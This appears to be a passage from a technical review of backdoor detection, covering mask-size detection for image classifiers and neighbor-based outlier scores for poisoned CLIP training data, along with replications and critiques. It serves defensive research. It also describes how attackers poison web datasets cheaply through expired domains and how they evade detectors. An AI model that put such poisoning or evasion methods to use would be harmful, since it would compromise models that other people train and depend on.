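This is a good use of CD because it doesn't need a precise threshold. With 50,000 training images, the suspicious set has 1,250 images and the clean set has 35,000. The 13,750 in between are in neither set. At a 5% poisoning rate, the suspicious set can contain at most half of the backdoored images, but unlearning needs only enough examples to weaken the link between trigger and label.

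### Small masks without an attacker

Huang and colleagues also applied CD to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as blond hair, heavy makeup and gender. They did not plant any triggers. They trained a classifier for each attribute and selected the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks. Then they measured whether any other attribute $j$ was unusually common or rare among the images selected for attribute $i$:

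$$s(j,i)=\frac{P_{ij}-P_j}{\max(P_j,\,1-P_j)}$$

$P_j$ is the share of all training images with attribute $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of selected images with that attribute. If 15% of all faces had blond hair but 90% of the selected ones did, the score would be 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88.

Blond hair and heavy makeup had the highest scores for the gender classifier. Earlier research had identified both as shortcuts that networks use to predict gender in CelebA. The study also linked beards with being male and makeup with arched eyebrows. Brown and black hair had strongly negative scores for gender. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that gender is harder to predict for people with those hair colors, but the scores may be negative just because the selection included many blonds, and few people have two hair colors.

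A small mask therefore shows that the model relies on very little of an image, which can happen because of tampering or because of an ordinary correlation in the data. Huang and colleagues present finding such correlations as a second use for CD and advise examining images with small masks even in a dataset without backdoors. For a defender looking for backdoors, these correlations cause false alarms. Looking at the pattern can sometimes distinguish the two cases, because a checkered square in a corner is easy to tell from hair. It helps less with whole-image triggers, whose patterns are scattered pixels with no obvious meaning.

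### Attackers who know about CD

An attacker who knows that CD looks for small masks has a reason to make the model rely on more of the image. Huang and colleagues found that larger and more visible triggers reduced detection, but a patch had to be about as large as the picture's main content to evade it. Weaker triggers and lower poisoning rates also made detection harder, but they lowered the attack success rate. The researchers then gave the attacker control of the training procedure, which CD's threat model rules out, and trained networks to spread their attention across backdoored images. CD still detected most of the attacks. Masks grew for attacks that change an image's overall style, but those attacks then succeeded no more than 40% of the time.

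Huang and colleagues conclude that evading CD makes an attack either easier to see or less likely to succeed. Visibility matters only if someone looks at the images, and nobody is likely to check every picture in a large collection. The researchers' tests were also limited to CIFAR-10, mostly with ResNet-18.

### Tests by other groups

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, compared CD-L with a detector of their own. This group is separate from the one behind RNP. They used CD's original code and published settings, trained ResNet-18 networks with seven attacks, and averaged the results over ten runs:

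| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Backdoored images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 85.5% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 82.8% | 16.2% |
| GTSRB | 10% | 50.3% | 18.5% |
| GTSRB | 5% | 30.3% | 18.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 73.4% | 16.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 58.6% | 16.4% |

(One of the seven attacks, Adaptive-Blend, had a poisoning rate of 1% or 2% throughout.)

The CIFAR-10 results largely agree with the original paper. At the 10% poisoning rate, CD-L caught at least 86% of the backdoored images for six of the seven attacks, but only 43.2% for Adaptive-Blend. That attack adds training images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. The WaNet attack in these tests also added such images, whereas Huang and colleagues had borrowed only WaNet's trigger. CD-L's detection of WaNet fell from 86.3% to 43.0%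 when the poisoning rate was halved.

The traffic-sign results are evidence against the idea that backdoored images have small masks. At the 10% rate, CD-L caught 3.1% of the WaNet images while flagging 18.2% of the clean ones, so WaNet images were less likely than clean ones to have small masks. This may be because traffic signs are simple enough for a network to recognize a clean one from a few pixels. CD-L did catch 91.1% of the images backdoored with BadNets, the only attack that Huang and colleagues had tried on this dataset.

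The results disagree most for BadNets on larger photographs. Huang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 100% for ResNet-18 on their 200-class ImageNet subset. Li, Chen and colleagues measured 47.4%, slightly worse than guessing, on Tiny ImageNet, which also has 200 classes but much smaller images. CD's published settings do not cover Tiny ImageNet, and a poor choice of $\alpha$ might explain part of the gap.

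Li, Chen and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing CD with their own detector, which did much better. Their detector switches off random units in the network and flags images for which the model's confidence hardly changes. At the 10% rate, it caught between 92.9% and 99.4% of backdoored images on average, depending on the dataset, with false alarms similar to CD's. However, it needs a set of clean images 5% as large as the training set, while CD can screen training data without any.

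*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) describes an attack on which CD fails for a different reason. The attacker edits only the last layer of a finished network, then at test time adds a faint disturbance computed separately for each image. The masks of altered and clean images overlapped in size, and on CIFAR-10 the altered images had the larger masks. The attack poisons no training images, so it falls outside CD's threat model. It also has no common trigger for the network to learn, which may be why the masks are not small. Someone who downloads a finished network and wants to screen its inputs therefore can't assume that an image with a normal-sized mask is safe.

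## Isolated samples: detecting backdoors in image-text data

The classifiers in the CD and RNP experiments learned from images with one label each. CLIP learns from captions. Its image encoder and its text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and training moves the representation of each image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. For a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, the loss is

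$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between image $j$ and caption $k$, and $\tau$ is a learned scale. To classify a picture, a trained CLIP model compares it with captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest.

An attacker can add a trigger to some images and replace their captions with ones about bananas. Because the dataset has no class labels, a defender cannot check the classes one by one as Neural Cleanse does. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) poisoned just 0.01% of CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and CLIP then classified every triggered test image as a banana. Many of CC3M's links had expired, leaving 2.3 million pairs, so they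 poisoned only about 230 images.

Such an attack is cheap because curators of web datasets usually distribute links to images rather than the images themselves. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the images at its links. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset this way costs about $10, and that poisoning 0.1% costs about $10,000.

### Scoring isolation

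CLIP places the poisoned images close together and far from the clean images because they all share a trigger. However, Huang and colleagues compare images only within random batches of 2,048. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a backdoored image has about an 81% chance of being the only one in its batch. In that case, its nearest neighbors are distant clean images.

The simplest score is the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbor, or $k$-dist, with $k=16$ by default. This can mislead where some regions are naturally sparser than others. A local outlier is a point whose surroundings are sparse compared with those of its own neighbors. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) measures this by dividing the point's $k$-dist by that of each neighbor and averaging the results:

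$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here $q$ is the image and $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbors. Suppose $k=3$, the image's third-nearest neighbor is 0.6 away, and the three neighbors have $k$-dists of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The ratios are 3, 2 and 2, so SLOF is about 2.3. A point in evenly spaced surroundings scores about 1.

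Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), from a 2024 paper that Bailey co-wrote, adds an exponent:

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}_o}$$

The exponent is an estimate of the local intrinsic dimensionality around the neighbor $o$, which describes how fast the number of points grows with distance. If a neighborhood has to be twice as wide to enclose the same number of points, the density is half as high on a line and a quarter as high on a plane. The same ratio of distances therefore has a larger effect on the DAO score where the dimensionality is higher. With a dimensionality of 2 around every neighbor, the ratios in the example become 9, 4 and 4, and DAO is about 5.7. SLOF is the special case in which every dimensionality is 1.

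### Detection on CC3M

Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on the poisoned data, scored every image and compared the rankings. They used ten attacks, including patches, blended pictures, warping, several triggers at once, and a targeted attack that attaches banana captions to one particular image. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.1%. They ran each attack with two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). SafeCLIP, one of the older methods in the comparison, trains CLIP while separating safe pairs from risky ones.

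| Detector | ResNet-50: average AUROC | ResNet-50: lowest | ViT: average AUROC | ViT: lowest | Scan time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 54.1% | 27.9% | 44.5% | 23.9% | 4.1 hours |
| CD | 93.4% | 48.7% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 11.2 hours |
| SafeCLIP | 72.7% | 46.4% | 72.3% | 44.2% | 0.2 hours |
| $k$-dist | 99.3% | 96.8% | 92.5% | 69.2% | 0.2 hours |
| SLOF | 99.4% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 71.5% | 0.2 hours |
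| DAO | 99.4% | 97.1% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 0.2 hours |

DAO has the better theory, but it did no better than SLOF, and plain $k$-dist did about as well as both. The scores seem to work mostly because backdoored images are far from everything else, and detecting that doesn't require comparing densities. All three scores were weaker with the ViT. Huang and colleagues suggest scanning with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data.

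Huang and colleagues moved away from CD because it did not separate backdoored images from clean ones well enough on CLIP. CD is also too slow for web-scale datasets because it runs a separate 100-step optimization for every image. The neighbor-based scores need only one representation per image and some distance calculations. On four Nvidia A100 processors, they scanned CC3M in about 15 minutes. At the same speeds, CD would take about 81 days to scan 400 million pairs, about the size of the dataset behind OpenAI's original CLIP, and DAO would take less than two days. These times exclude the initial training of the CLIP model, which took about 100 processor-hours per attack.

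Mask size is an unreliable signal on CLIP. Huang and colleagues found that backdoored images had larger masks than clean ones, the opposite of what CD relies on in classifiers, so they reversed its rule. The reversed rule worked well for most attacks on the ResNet-50. On the ViT, it scored 8.4% against the patch attack, which means backdoored images had smaller masks there and the original rule would have scored 91.6%. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which rule to use.

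Anti-Backdoor Learning fails for a different reason. It flags samples with unusually low loss, but a pair's loss in CLIP depends partly on which other pairs are in the batch.

Even an AUROC above 99% leaves many false alarms when so few images are poisoned. To catch 95% of the images with the patch trigger, DAO wrongly flagged 0.28% of the clean ones. In CC3M, that would mean flagging about 6,400 clean images along with about 220 backdoored ones, so only one flagged image in 30 would be backdoored.

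This matters less for cleaning a web dataset than for cleaning a small labeled one. Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained CLIP from scratch. The success rate fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks, but was 9.6% for a photo-filter trigger and 15.0% for three triggers with different targets. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, but it was only about 17% before the deletion because CC3M is a small dataset for CLIP.

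### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ranked the original CC3M images by their DAO scores. Many of the top-ranked images were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available, still paired with the old captions. This helps explain why deleting a tenth of the data did so little harm.

They also found 798 similar images, about 0.03% of the dataset, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." They suspected that CLIP had learned the picture as a trigger. To test this, they adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a small pattern that would move an image's representation towards that caption. Starting from one of the cake images, they recovered a pattern that worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. They repeated the search on a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. That model had been trained on the larger CC12M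 dataset, and the pattern worked 98.92% of the time.

A search like this might find a powerful pattern for any caption, so Huang and colleagues tried "a photo of great white shark" as a control. Two attempts produced patterns that worked 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. The gap between these rates and 92.38% supports their interpretation, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the shark searches started from random noise. Starting from a picture of a shark, or of some other common object with varied captions, would have been a better test. CLIP should also recognize a cake pasted into a picture, which may account for part of the 92.38%.

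The detector had found something the model learned from ordinary data, as CD did with the hair-color shortcuts in CelebA. In this case it was repetition, which is common in web datasets.

### When backdoored images are not isolated

Backdoored images should stop being isolated once a batch contains enough of them to be one another's neighbors. Huang and colleagues tested this with the patch trigger. With $k=16$, SLOF's AUROC was 99.87% at a poisoning rate of 5% but 63.00% at 10%. Increasing $k$ to 256 raised the AUROC at the 10% rate to 99.99%. A batch at that rate has about 205 backdoored images, so 256 neighbors must include clean ones.

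The result at 5% is harder to explain. Detection was nearly perfect even though such a batch has about 100 backdoored images, more than enough for each to have 16 backdoored neighbors. Being alone in a batch therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Presumably the backdoored images were still more spread out among themselves than clean images are.

Huang and colleagues consider poisoning rates of 5% or more unrealistic for web-scale data because of the cost. Such rates are more realistic when someone fine-tunes CLIP on a few thousand pairs from an unknown source.

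DAO has trouble detecting attacks that leave captions unchanged, even at low poisoning rates. When the attacker put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas, DAO scored 97.1% with the ResNet-50 and 70.8% with the ViT, although the attack succeeded only 19% of the time on the ViT. On two other web datasets, CC12M and RedCaps, DAO scored about 89% with the ResNet-50, its lowest result on either dataset. The patched images probably look less isolated because they lie closer to ordinary banana pictures.

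Rare but clean images also have distant neighbors, so the scores cannot separate them from poisoned ones. Huang and colleagues found little change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks after filtering. The clearest loss was in a test of simple classifiers trained on CLIP's representations, where average accuracy fell from 57.3% to 54.2%. Averages over common subjects such as food, cars and animals would not show whether filtering had removed most of CLIP's examples of something unusual.

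An attacker who knows about the detector could try to make poisoned images look less isolated. Huang and colleagues simulated this by adding the poisoned images' SLOF score to the training loss. Detection improved slightly, from 99.86% to 100%. They argue that an image can blend into one batch but not into every batch a defender might draw. But they tested only one trigger, and the attack changed the training rather than the poisoned images.

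### Detection during training

Filtering requires training CLIP twice, once to find the bad samples and once without them. For classifiers, Bailey co-wrote a defense that needs only one training run. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adds a second, smaller output branch to the early layers of a network. This branch learns triggers quickly because they are easy to learn. After each pass through the data, the 20% of samples whose loss has dropped fastest go to the second branch, and the other 80% go to the main network. The most suspicious 1% also go to the main network, but with new labels that the main network predicts. The defender discards the second branch after training.

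With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, nine attacks had an average success rate of 5.83% against the newer method, compared with 8.58% against the original Anti-Backdoor Learning. Clean accuracy was 0.66 points higher. The newer method did worst against an attack that combines features of ordinary objects, which succeeded 25.64% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also tested three attacks on time series such as heart recordings, where average success rates were between 3% and 7%. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried 13 defenses on time-series forecasting. They did not test the newer method, but they did test the original Anti-Backdoor Learning, which gave almost no protection. The losses of poisoned and clean samples converged within a few passes through the data. The newer method relies on the same kind of difference between samples, and it also corrects class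 labels, which forecasting does not have.

### Later tests on vision-language models

In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DAO against nine attacks with 0.5% of CC3M poisoned. Its average AUROC was 92.9%, lower than in the original experiments with a ResNet-50. Simply measuring how well each image matches its caption scored 96.1%, and their own detector, CASCADE, scored 98.7%. CASCADE first looks for mismatched pairs, then for captions that resemble those of the most suspicious pairs. DAO does not use the match between image and caption, which is useful information when an attacker has replaced the caption.

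DAO was still an effective defense in these tests. After filtering, the average attack success rate fell from 80.37% to 3.71%, and the highest rate was 11.62%. CASCADE reduced the average to 0.12% and preserved slightly more accuracy.

Some of the detection figures are doubtful, however. Chen and colleagues report that DAO caught every BadNets sample while flagging 2.06% of clean ones. That would require an AUROC of at least 97.9%, but they give 95.3%. Seven of their false-alarm rates for Anti-Backdoor Learning and SafeCLIP also match those of Huang and colleagues to two decimal places, even though Huang and colleagues measured theirs at lower poisoning rates and when catching 95% of poisoned samples, not all of them. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the comparison should be repeated independently.

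In *BadCLIP++* (2026), DAO detected 68% to 94% of poisoned samples across eleven attacks, but these figures are hard to judge without its false-alarm rates.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, object that the method of Huang and colleagues is no use when the training data are private, as they often are for vision-language models. Their detector searches a text encoder for an input that acts like a trigger. It found such inputs in OpenAI's official CLIP model, which they believe nobody had deliberately backdoored, so they had to add a step to tell these natural backdoors from deliberate ones.
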